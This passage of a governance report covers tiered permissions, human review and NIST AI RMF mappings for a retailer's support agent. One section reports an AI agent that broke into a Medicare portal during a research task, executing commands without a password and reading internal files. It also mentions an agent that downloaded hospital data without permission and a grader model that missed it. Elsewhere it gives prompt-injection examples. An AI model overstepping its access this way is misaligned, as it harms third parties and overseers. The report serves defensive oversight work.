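For example, the retailer might let the agent pay refunds of up to $300 by itself for 90 days. If nobody renews the permission, the limit returns to $200. This automatic return is useful because a busy manager has little reason to review a permission that causes no visible trouble. The payment software has to enforce the expiry date, because a date recorded only in a document won't stop a refund.

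The record should count the harmful refunds that the agent proposed, including those that employees stopped. If the retailer counted only its losses, a good approval gate would produce a clean record, which the retailer might then take as a reason to remove the gate. The same circular reasoning can affect risk scores.

Suppose employees review n proposals and find none harmful. If each proposal independently has probability p of being harmful, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the harm rate of about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this bound, the chance of finding no harmful proposals would be below 5%.

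At 30 large refunds a day, employees review 3,000 in 100 days. If none is harmful, the retailer has evidence that the rate of harmful proposals is below 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 harmless refunds, or 1,000 days. If one proposal is harmful, the count can continue, but the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of refunds reviewed. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would then take about 158 days instead of 100.

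This assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful proposal. If they detect only a share d, the chance that a proposal is harmful and a reviewer notices it is p × d, so the upper bound on p becomes 3/(n·d). The table sets d to the invented 90% rate from the earlier comparison of gates, the 75.8% that volunteers achieved with the best review screen, and the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers achieved.

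| Share detected | Upper bound after 100 clean days | Days to show less than 1 in 1,000 | Days to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 900 | 111 | 1,111 |
| 75.8% | 1 in 758 | 132 | 1,319 |
| 13.6% | 1 in 136 | 735 | 7,353 |

With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, the last figure is about 20 years. The retailer therefore has to use planted test cases to measure how often reviewers detect problems before it can interpret a clean record.

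A harm rate of 1 in 1,000 may be low enough for refunds. It allows about 11 harmful large refunds a year, costing roughly $10,000 at $900 each, while reviewing all the large refunds at five minutes each takes more than 900 hours a year. On these figures, the retailer could reasonably let the agent pay large refunds without review, if the rate stayed the same after the gate was removed. The case for widening the agent's authority is much weaker for permission changes. At 20 changes a day, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 1,500 days, and each harmful change exposes a customer's private history.

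Widening an agent's authority also reduces the evidence available for deciding whether to renew it. Suppose ten of the 30 large refunds each day are between $200 and $300. Once the agent pays these without approval, a 10% audit covers one a day, or 90 during the trial period. Even if none of the 90 is harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful refunds is about 1 in 30. Auditing all ten each day would cover 900 refunds and, if none were harmful, lower the bound to about 1 in 300. This takes the same time as approving them, but customers no longer wait for their money. The retailer would do well to audit every newly permitted refund during the first period and reduce the sample only after that.

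### Attackers who wait and models that change

The 3/n calculation treats future refunds as more draws from the same process. This is fairly reasonable for honest mistakes, such as misread delivery codes, but attackers choose when to act. A criminal who learns that the retailer relaxes its limits after 100 clean days can add to the good record by making a few honest returns while waiting. Dishonest customers may also hold back because an employee reads every large claim, and start claiming once that stops.

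Attacks also come in groups. A method that works once may bring 100 fraudulent requests in a night, and a record of 3,000 refunds without incident doesn't show whether a method nobody has tried yet would work. NIST's tests of newly developed attacks showed that the success rate can rise sharply without any change to the model. The retailer should therefore keep the daily cap and the limits per order and card however good the record is, so that it knows the most it could lose if the record proves misleading.

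A new model makes the old record much less relevant, because the record describes how a different program behaved. The 1,000-day target is therefore unrealistic, since the retailer would have to use the same model for almost three years. The retailer can quickly gather some evidence about a new model by running 3,000 saved requests through it with the payment system disconnected, then comparing its proposals with employees' earlier decisions. But saved requests contain only past attacks, so independent testers should also write new ones. Until both tests are complete, the retailer should not give the new model any authority it granted the old one based on its record.

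### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal that the government agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

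OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept access to the server.

The breach was a cybersecurity incident for Services Australia, and it also appears to meet the later federal definition of a control incident. OpenAI had given the agent a research task, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed government websites in unauthorised ways.

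The safeguards OpenAI usually puts on its public models did little here because this internal agent ran without them. It could reach other people's servers, though internal agents can seem low-risk because no customer uses them. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the October guidance focuses especially on unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards.

Requiring people to approve individual actions would not have been practical either. OpenAI's later review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", far too many for people to approve each web request. A reviewer might also have approved a visit to a public page about medical spending, since that was the task.

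The baseline and enhanced tiers were the most directly relevant to the breach. A network allowlist could have kept the agent away from the portal, but a list for research on Australian medical spending might well have included it. Saved copies of public pages would have been safer because the agent would have had no live server to attack. Automatic monitoring might also have stopped the run after the failed attempts on the first health body.

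OpenAI's later changes fit this reading. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's report on a related case, in which an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI responded to that and other incidents with automatic controls. It blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all evaluation and reinforcement learning traffic.

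The delay matters just as much for reassessment. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, so anyone who reviewed the agent's tier in July would have seen a clean record. In the calculation above, the detection rate for this breach was zero until August, and no number of days without a reported incident can make up for that. Forlini reports that OpenAI found most of its 19 disclosed incidents months after they occurred. In the hospital case, a second model that graded the agent's work did not consistently flag the behaviour.

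OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, emailing an address meant for public tip-offs. Staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox. The October guidance includes separate practices for coordinating with affected parties and notifying government. It also recommends a channel for receiving reports from outsiders, which is useful only if staff monitor it.

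### From suspension to restart

The October guidance lists evidence collection and then shutdown under "Respond", and under "Recover" it lists verifying and strengthening containment before a restart. The retailer can base a procedure for its own agent on these steps but stop the agent first, because refunds can leave the company's account in seconds and cancelling the agent's credentials destroys no evidence.

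Preserving evidence may mean turning off a baseline control. The retailer normally deletes the agent's working environment after each conversation, including what the agent had read and stored. The stop procedure should therefore freeze the environment and save the log, the customer's messages, the model version and the permission settings. Running the same conversation again is a poor substitute for this evidence because the model may respond differently.

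The investigation then has to establish whether an attacker, the model, a wrong setting or a careless approval caused the harm, and whether the same thing happened to other customers. For a rented model, the retailer may need records that only the provider has. NIST lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work, so the retailer's contract should give it access to those records.

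Once the cause is found and repaired, the retailer should test the repair by repeating the original attack and several variations with payments disconnected. It should also repeat the test of its baseline controls with handwritten requests, and look for anything the agent left behind, such as hostile text in a shared memory or a password copied into a file. If investigators can't find the cause, the retailer can restart the agent without the tool involved.

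The head of customer service shouldn't make the decision to restart alone, because a growing queue of complaints gives them reason to hurry. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the guidance calls for policies on when to shut a model down and for executives, once informed of the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart. At the retailer, the head of security could also sign off after seeing the test results.

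The agent should resume at a stricter tier, because the repair has no track record yet. The retailer could restore lookups and replies first, then refunds, with an employee approving all 180 a day. Reviewing these and the 20 permission changes at three minutes each would take ten hours a day. The retailer would also have 3,000 reviewed refunds in about 17 days instead of 100. Hurried reviewers may miss more, so the retailer should keep planting test cases and use the detection rate from those weeks when it decides whether small refunds can go through without approval again.

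## Mapping the tiers onto the four NIST functions

To restart its agent after an incident, the retailer decides who may approve the restart (Govern), finds out what the fault could affect (Map), tests the repair (Measure) and keeps some tools switched off (Manage). This one decision about one tier draws on all four functions of the NIST AI RMF, so it would be a mistake to pair each tier with its own function, such as baseline controls with Govern and human review with Manage.

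NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists its intended outcomes, divides the four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Organisations may choose among these and, once they have a governance structure, may carry out the functions in any order. NIST expects most users to set up Govern first, then move to Map, and then to Measure or Manage.

Every tier needs all four functions, though in different amounts. Even the agent that checks the retailer's web pages for broken links needs somebody responsible for it, a note of what it can reach, a test that it can't change the pages, and a way to switch it off. This may take an afternoon for the link checker, but it will take weeks for the support agent, and some of the work is ongoing.

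Eighteen of the 72 subcategories directly concern tiers and human review. Many of the others cover topics such as fairness, energy use and intellectual property. A retailer that maps its tiers has therefore covered about a quarter of the framework and shouldn't tell a customer that it has mapped its whole AI programme.

### Govern: who sets the tiers

GOVERN 1.3 is the closest the framework comes to tiers. Under it, an organisation has a process for determining "the needed level of risk management activities" from its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. NIST doesn't say how many levels there should be or which controls belong in each. The retailer meets this subcategory with the written rule that sorts its agent's five actions into tiers, including the $200 threshold for refunds.

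GOVERN 1.4 also calls for transparent policies and controls that follow the organisation's risk priorities. At the retailer, employees should be able to read why a permission change needs approval but a lookup doesn't. If the threshold exists only as a number in the payment software, nobody outside the development team can question it.

GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Executives should set both the acceptable loss and the budget for review, because a manager who controls only one will tend to protect it at the expense of the other. The executives don't have to review refunds themselves.

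Under GOVERN 3.2, an organisation has policies that "define and differentiate" the roles of the people who oversee AI systems. For example, it can let one employee approve a refund, another stop the agent, and a third change the threshold, so that an attacker who steals one employee's password can't do all three.

NIST oddly put GOVERN 3.2 in a category about workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. A company that skipped the category because of its title would miss the only Govern subcategory specifically about human oversight. The White House wants references to diversity, equity and inclusion removed, so NIST may well renumber the subcategory in version 2.0 even if it keeps the content.

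### Map: what could go wrong and who is watching

Under MAP 1.5, the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances. GOVERN 1.3 depends on this step, although Govern usually comes first. NIST acknowledges that some subcategories have to precede others in a different function. The retailer should write the tolerance down before it sets the tiers. It should use a number where possible, such as "at most $30,000 a day in small refunds", because a phrase like "low tolerance for fraud" can't be compared with anything.

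Under MAP 5.1, the organisation documents the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact, drawing on evidence such as past uses and public incident reports. MAP 5.1 doesn't specify whether likelihood means before or after controls are in place. An organisation could therefore follow it and still mix up inherent and residual risk, so the retailer should record a separate figure for each.

MAP 4.2 covers the internal risk controls for each component of the system, including components from other companies. For the support agent, the retailer would list what protects the rented model, the refund tool, the account system and the courier's tracking service. Making this list often reveals a component that nobody has protected because everyone assumed the supplier had.

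Under MAP 3.5, the subcategory most directly about human review, processes for human oversight are "defined, assessed, and documented" in line with the policies from Govern. Organisations find it easy to define and document an approval gate but then forget to assess it. MAP 3.4 applies the same three steps to the proficiency of the people who operate the system. A certificate of attendance at a training course is weak evidence of proficiency. The retailer would do better to keep each reviewer's results on practice requests, with separate sets for refund fraud and account theft.

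### Measure: whether the controls work

Most of the evidence on human review belongs under MEASURE 1.2, which covers regular assessment of how well an organisation's existing controls work. The planted test cases assess the approval gate. A tester can assess the automatic controls by trying to exceed the hourly lookup limit or the daily refund cap.

MEASURE 2.4 covers monitoring the system's behaviour in production. The retailer might track the number of lookups per hour, the refunds per payment card and the share of large refunds that employees refuse. A sudden fall in refusals could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewers have stopped reading, so the retailer can interpret this figure only alongside the detection rate from MEASURE 1.2.

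The wording of MEASURE 2.7 is surprisingly weak. It specifies only that the system's security and resilience "are evaluated and documented". A documented evaluation in which the fake notice hijacked the agent every time would satisfy the literal wording.

MEASURE 2.6 is much stricter. The organisation demonstrates that the system is safe, that its residual risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can fail safely. At the retailer, failing safely would mean that large refunds stop when the approval software breaks down, rather than go through unapproved. But MEASURE 2.6 concerns safety risks, and it is debatable whether a stolen customer account is one. The retailer should apply this stricter test to security as well, because otherwise no subcategory under Measure obliges it to act on a bad result.

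### Manage: treating the risk and stopping the agent

MANAGE 1.2 ranks risks for treatment by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods". The last criterion is realistic, but it also lets an organisation leave a serious risk untreated because it has no money that year. In that case, somebody should record that the organisation has accepted the risk.

Acceptance is one of four possible responses in MANAGE 1.3. The retailer uses the others too:

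- It mitigates refund fraud with the daily cap and the approval gate.
- It can transfer some of the financial loss to an insurer, though a customer whose address has leaked gets nothing back from that.
- It can avoid account theft through the agent by removing the tool for changing permissions.
- It accepts some false claims below $200.

MANAGE 1.4 covers only residual risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users", so the retailer's own losses don't count. The retailer's entry in Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix listed false claims below $200 as the residual risk of refunds, which is useful for the retailer but leaves out its customers. To meet MANAGE 1.4, the retailer also has to record the residual risks to customers, such as the agent revealing an address in a reply.

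NIST defines negative residual risk here as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". This definition is loose, because mitigation rarely removes a risk completely. The retailer should also count the harmful requests that its reviewers miss, even though it has mitigated the risk as a whole.

MANAGE 2.4 covers the ability to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. It includes both the mechanism and the assignment of responsibility, so a stop button doesn't meet it if nobody knows they are allowed to press it.

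Finally, MANAGE 4.1 covers plans for monitoring a system after deployment, including "appeal and override". An employee who refuses the agent's proposed $900 refund is overriding it, and a customer who insists that her coffee machine did arrive broken is appealing. Appeals deserve more attention than they usually get in discussions of security, because any reviewer careful enough to stop fraud will sometimes refuse an honest request.

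### The support agent, tier by tier

The table below applies the subcategories to the retailer's three tiers. Each cell lists one action and the record that would show an auditor it happened. All three rows apply to the support agent.

| Tier | Govern | Map | Measure | Manage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | An executive signs the list of compulsory controls. Record: the signed policy and any exceptions | The security team lists the agent's tools, data and permissions. Record: a dated inventory | A tester writes harmful requests by hand and sends them to the tools. Record: each request and whether the software blocked it | Staff cancel the agent's credentials in a drill. Record: who did it and how long it took |
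| Enhanced | Executives set the daily refund cap at $30,000. Record: the decision and its expiry date | The security team works out the worst day for lookups and refunds. Record: the calculation, before controls | A tester tries to exceed every limit with payments disconnected. Record: the blocked attempts and the alerts | Software stops refunds at the cap and passes the rest to staff. Record: the blocked requests and what staff decided |
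| Human review | The head of customer service names reviewers who are free to refuse. Record: their job descriptions and rota | The retailer writes the review procedure and tests its reviewers. Record: the procedure and each reviewer's results | The security team plants one fake fraudulent request a day. Record: the detection rate and the number of honest requests refused | An employee approves or refuses each large refund and permission change. Record: her name, the exact request and what she saw |

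Most of the records under Govern and Map are documents written in advance, so they show what the retailer intended. The records under Measure and Manage come mainly from tests and the running system, so they show how the agent behaves. An auditor who looked only at the Govern and Map columns could give a good report to an agent that nobody had tested.

### Where three published mappings put human review

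Published mappings differ in how finely they divide the framework, and they don't agree on where a person's approval belongs.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) maps its controls onto whole functions, without subcategories. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. In one example, close to the retailer's problem, a customer's support ticket contains instructions for an agent to collect logs from the company's data stores and upload them to an attacker's website.

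Errico and colleagues' summary table links 13 kinds of attack or weakness to the functions. Manage appears in all 13 rows, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Govern appears in nine, Measure in eight and Map in only two. The low count for Map is hard to reconcile with NIST's statement that its outcomes are "the basis for the measure and manage functions". But Errico and colleagues describe plenty of mapping work in their text, including inventories and data-flow diagrams, so the table probably understates how much they recommend.

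Human review in this scheme mostly means that administrators vet a server or tool before any agent may use it. The mapping puts this kind of central control under Govern, but it has no clear place for a person's approval of a single action, such as a $900 refund.

Errico and colleagues also argue that the AI RMF concentrates on model-level risks such as bias and doesn't specifically address agents that choose their own tools. Their point about agents is fair, but they overstate the focus on model-level risks, since the framework has subcategories for the security of the whole system, components from other companies and monitoring in production.

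*AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source platform for governing AI agents and assigns the platform's parts to the four functions. It also includes a table of responsibilities for each function. Each row names an activity and marks who does the work ("responsible"), who answers for it ("accountable"), and whom to consult or inform.

Huang and colleagues' Govern table includes setting the risk tiers, for which executives are accountable and compliance staff responsible. It also lists the human-in-the-loop gates and the thresholds for the kill switch. The Manage table covers using the kill switch, and a separate summary also places the "incident broker", which sends critical decisions to a person, under Manage. They thus sensibly separate making the rules for human intervention from intervening.

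The roles assigned in the tables are more troubling. For the gates and thresholds, executives are accountable, but the responsible party is the "Governing-Orchestrator Agent", which is AI software. For quarantining a misbehaving component, the same software is accountable. It can carry out a quarantine very quickly, but it can't justify the decision to a board or face consequences for it, so nobody really answers for the decision. The row for triggering the kill switch lists no accountable party. This may be a slip, but under MANAGE 2.4 somebody should have noticed it before the platform went into use.

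The most detailed of the three is the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which goes through the AI RMF subcategory by subcategory. For MAP 3.5, on human oversight, it lists six controls:

- a steering committee
- reports to the governing body
- published security documentation
- general governance of AI
- operational security
- standard operating procedures

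A company could have all six and still let its agent pay every refund without asking anyone. The catalogue has a control for human review of high-risk actions, AAT-16.12, but the March 2026 version of the mapping doesn't include it. The entry for MANAGE 4.1 lists four controls on monitoring, independent assessment and feedback, but none on override. The mapping does match MANAGE 2.4 to a control that names the criteria for deactivating an AI system and the people responsible for doing so.

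| Mapping | Level of detail | Main place for human review |
|---|---|---|
| Errico and colleagues | Whole functions | Govern, as the vetting of servers and tools |
| Huang and colleagues (AAGATE) | Whole functions, with named roles | Govern for the gates and thresholds, Manage for interventions |
| Secure Controls Framework | Subcategories | Map, through committees, reports and procedures |

### One function or several

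The AI RMF supports spreading human review over several functions, and NIST writes that some subcategories have "elements that apply to multiple functions". NIST mentions oversight roles in GOVERN 3.2, oversight processes in MAP 3.5 and override in MANAGE 4.1. MAP 2.2 covers documenting how people may oversee a system's output. No MEASURE subcategory mentions human oversight in the same way, but MEASURE 1.2 applies to an approval gate because the gate is an existing control.

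Assigning the approval gate to one function still has practical advantages. If four teams each own part of the gate, each may assume that another team checks whether it works. A single entry gives the gate one owner and prevents the retailer from counting it four times to make its mapping look more complete.

The retailer can have both advantages by giving the gate one owner and four entries. MAP 3.5 is the natural main entry because it is entirely about human oversight. The retailer can link it to the reviewers' roles under Govern, the detection rate under Measure and the decision log under Manage. The MAP 3.5 entry alone would show that somebody had designed a gate, but it wouldn't prompt anyone to ask how many harmful requests got through.

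### Five ways a control can relate to a requirement

The Secure Controls Framework shows how well a control matches a requirement, which many mappings leave readers to guess because they just list the two side by side. It uses five relations from set theory, based on NIST's report IR 8477. Each relation describes how the content of a requirement, such as a subcategory, compares with that of a control. The examples below are the retailer's.

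| The requirement is... | Meaning | Example | Does the control cover all of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the control | Both have the same content | MAP 1.5 and a rule that executives set and record risk tolerances | Yes |
| A subset of the control | The control contains the requirement and more | GOVERN 3.2 and a handbook that defines every role in the company, including AI oversight | Yes |
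| A superset of the control | The requirement contains the control and more | MAP 3.5 and a procedure for reviewing large refunds only | No |
| Intersecting with the control | They overlap, but each has content the other lacks | MEASURE 1.2 and planted test cases, which measure one control and also train reviewers | No |
| Unrelated to the control | They don't overlap | MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact, and the approval gate | No |

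The last column matters most to an auditor. "Intersects with" means that part of the requirement is still uncovered, but readers can easily mistake a filled cell for full coverage. Each mapping also has a strength score from 1 to 10, according to the Secure Controls Framework, which applies the method to more than 262 laws, regulations and frameworks.

In the AI RMF mapping, every "equal" and every "subset of" has a score of 10. MAP 3.5, which covers human oversight, is marked as a subset of the general AI governance control, which calls for a company to have policies and practices for AI risks and carry them out effectively. This is correct in a sense, since good AI governance would include human oversight. But the control is so broad that it gives almost no guidance on oversight, and the high score makes this very general match look like the strongest one in the row.

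The mapping's grades look more exact than the judgements behind them, and some are hard to accept. The mapping marks MEASURE 1.1 and MEASURE 1.2 as both equal to one control, on measures of performance, which implies that they equal each other. But MEASURE 1.1 concerns choosing ways to measure AI risks, and MEASURE 1.2 concerns whether the metrics are appropriate and the existing controls work. A different control in the catalogue repeats much of the wording of MEASURE 1.2 almost exactly, yet the mapping marks the two only as intersecting.

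"Intersects with" causes a different problem when companies use the catalogue to link one requirement to another. The control on published documentation intersects with both MAP 3.5, on human oversight, and GOVERN 6.1, which includes the risk of infringing another company's intellectual property. That doesn't mean human oversight has much to do with intellectual property. The same control appears under ten entries in the AI RMF mapping, so a company that writes good policy documents would seem to make progress on all ten.

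Readers can see these faults because the Secure Controls Framework publishes each relation separately. They can't check the mapping by Errico and colleagues in the same way, since almost any control has something to do with the Manage function.

### What a mapping proves

A mapping shows that an organisation has considered a topic and can name a control for it, but not that the control works. If the retailer's reviewers stopped reading refund requests and approved everything, nearly every cell in the mapping would stay accurate. The procedure would still exist, the reviewers would still have passed their tests, and every large refund would still have a named reviewer's approval. The detection rate would fall, but the retailer would notice only if it kept planting test cases.

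An auditor can learn more from the payments. If she picks 60 refunds above $200 at random and finds that each was approved before it was paid, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of large refunds bypassed the gate. Software can compare all of the roughly 11,000 large refunds a year with the decision log, and any payment without an approval bypassed the gate. Even a perfect match shows only that somebody clicked "approve" every time, so the auditor also needs the results of the planted tests.

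More elaborate proofs have the same limit. The AAGATE platform can post hourly cryptographic proofs that the number of incidents in its logs is within an agreed maximum. Such a proof could give an outsider good reason to trust the count without seeing private data, but it can cover only recorded incidents. For example, a proof based on OpenAI's incident log for July could have been mathematically valid and still missed the Medicare breach.

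The metrics that Errico and colleagues suggest need similar care. They include the rate of injection attempts and the number of data leaks the software blocked. A filter that misses every attack would report no attempts, so the dashboard would look the same as it would in a month without attacks.

The framework also leaves the most important choices to the organisation. NIST prescribes no tiers or specific controls, and the organisation sets its own risk tolerance. One retailer might require approval for every permission change. Another might let its agent change any account, decide that it can tolerate 50 stolen accounts a year, and document the decision carefully. Both could produce a tidy mapping, and the second could more easily show that its residual risk was within its tolerance. A business customer who relies on the mapping should therefore ask what the tolerance is, not just whether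 the retailer has one.

I think mappings are more than paperwork for its own sake.

For one thing, they give people a shared language. NIST, NSA and CISA refer to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, an older and more general security framework, throughout their October 2026 guidance on AI incidents. A security team that already organises its work by that framework can see which of its existing duties the new advice affects. The retailer's mapping can likewise help an auditor who has never heard of its three tiers.

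Mappings also reveal gaps if they are detailed enough. Anyone who looks for an approval gate in the Secure Controls Framework's entry for MAP 3.5 will notice that it is missing. Tables of responsibilities reveal gaps in accountability in the same way. The blank in AAGATE's row for the kill switch is a real finding, and prose about "clear lines of responsibility" would probably have hidden it.

The retailer can make its mapping more accurate with little effort. Beside each subcategory, it can record the relation to the control, the owner, and the date and result of the last test. "MAP 3.5: approval gate" then becomes "MAP 3.5: superset of the approval gate; head of customer service; tested in November; 27 of 30 caught". This makes old dates and missing results easy to spot. The mapping works best as an index to evidence kept elsewhere, and the retailer shouldn't count it as a control.

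### Two profiles that add detail

The AI RMF is general, so other documents, called profiles, fill in details for particular uses. Two are relevant here, and they take different approaches.

NIST published a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The profile divides cybersecurity into three focus areas, Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI for defence) and Thwart (resisting attacks that use AI). The support agent belongs under Secure, and Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* lists customer service among the draft's examples for that area.

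NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the functions, categories and subcategories of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, according to its abstract, rather than those of the AI RMF. The Cybersecurity Framework's functions are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Both frameworks have a Govern function with its own numbering, so the retailer should always write down which one it means.

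The Cybersecurity Framework suits security controls well because it would separate a permission limit, an alarm and a recovery plan into Protect, Detect and Recover. In the AI RMF, all three can fall under Manage, which is why Errico and colleagues used Manage in every row. The Cybersecurity Framework is less helpful for deciding whether the retailer should use an agent for a task at all, which the AI RMF covers under Map and Manage. The retailer could use the AI RMF to choose the tiers and the Cyber AI Profile to check what is in them, while NIST's SP 800-53 overlays would supply the individual controls.

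For now, the mapping would rely on a draft. NIST planned to release an initial public draft during 2026, with more material mapped to the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" after the federal change of terminology.

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, publishes a profile for general-purpose AI that keeps the AI RMF's subcategories and adds guidance under them. It first appeared in November 2023, and version 1.1 followed in January 2025. The profile is voluntary and mainly addresses developers of large models. Under MAP 1.5, for example, it advises developers to set thresholds for risks they consider unacceptable.

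The retailer doesn't train models, so it can't carry out much of this guidance itself. It can use the Berkeley profile to draw up questions for its model supplier, such as who tested the model for dangerous capabilities and what the supplier would do if the model crossed a threshold. The retailer would record the answers in its mapping under MAP 4.2.
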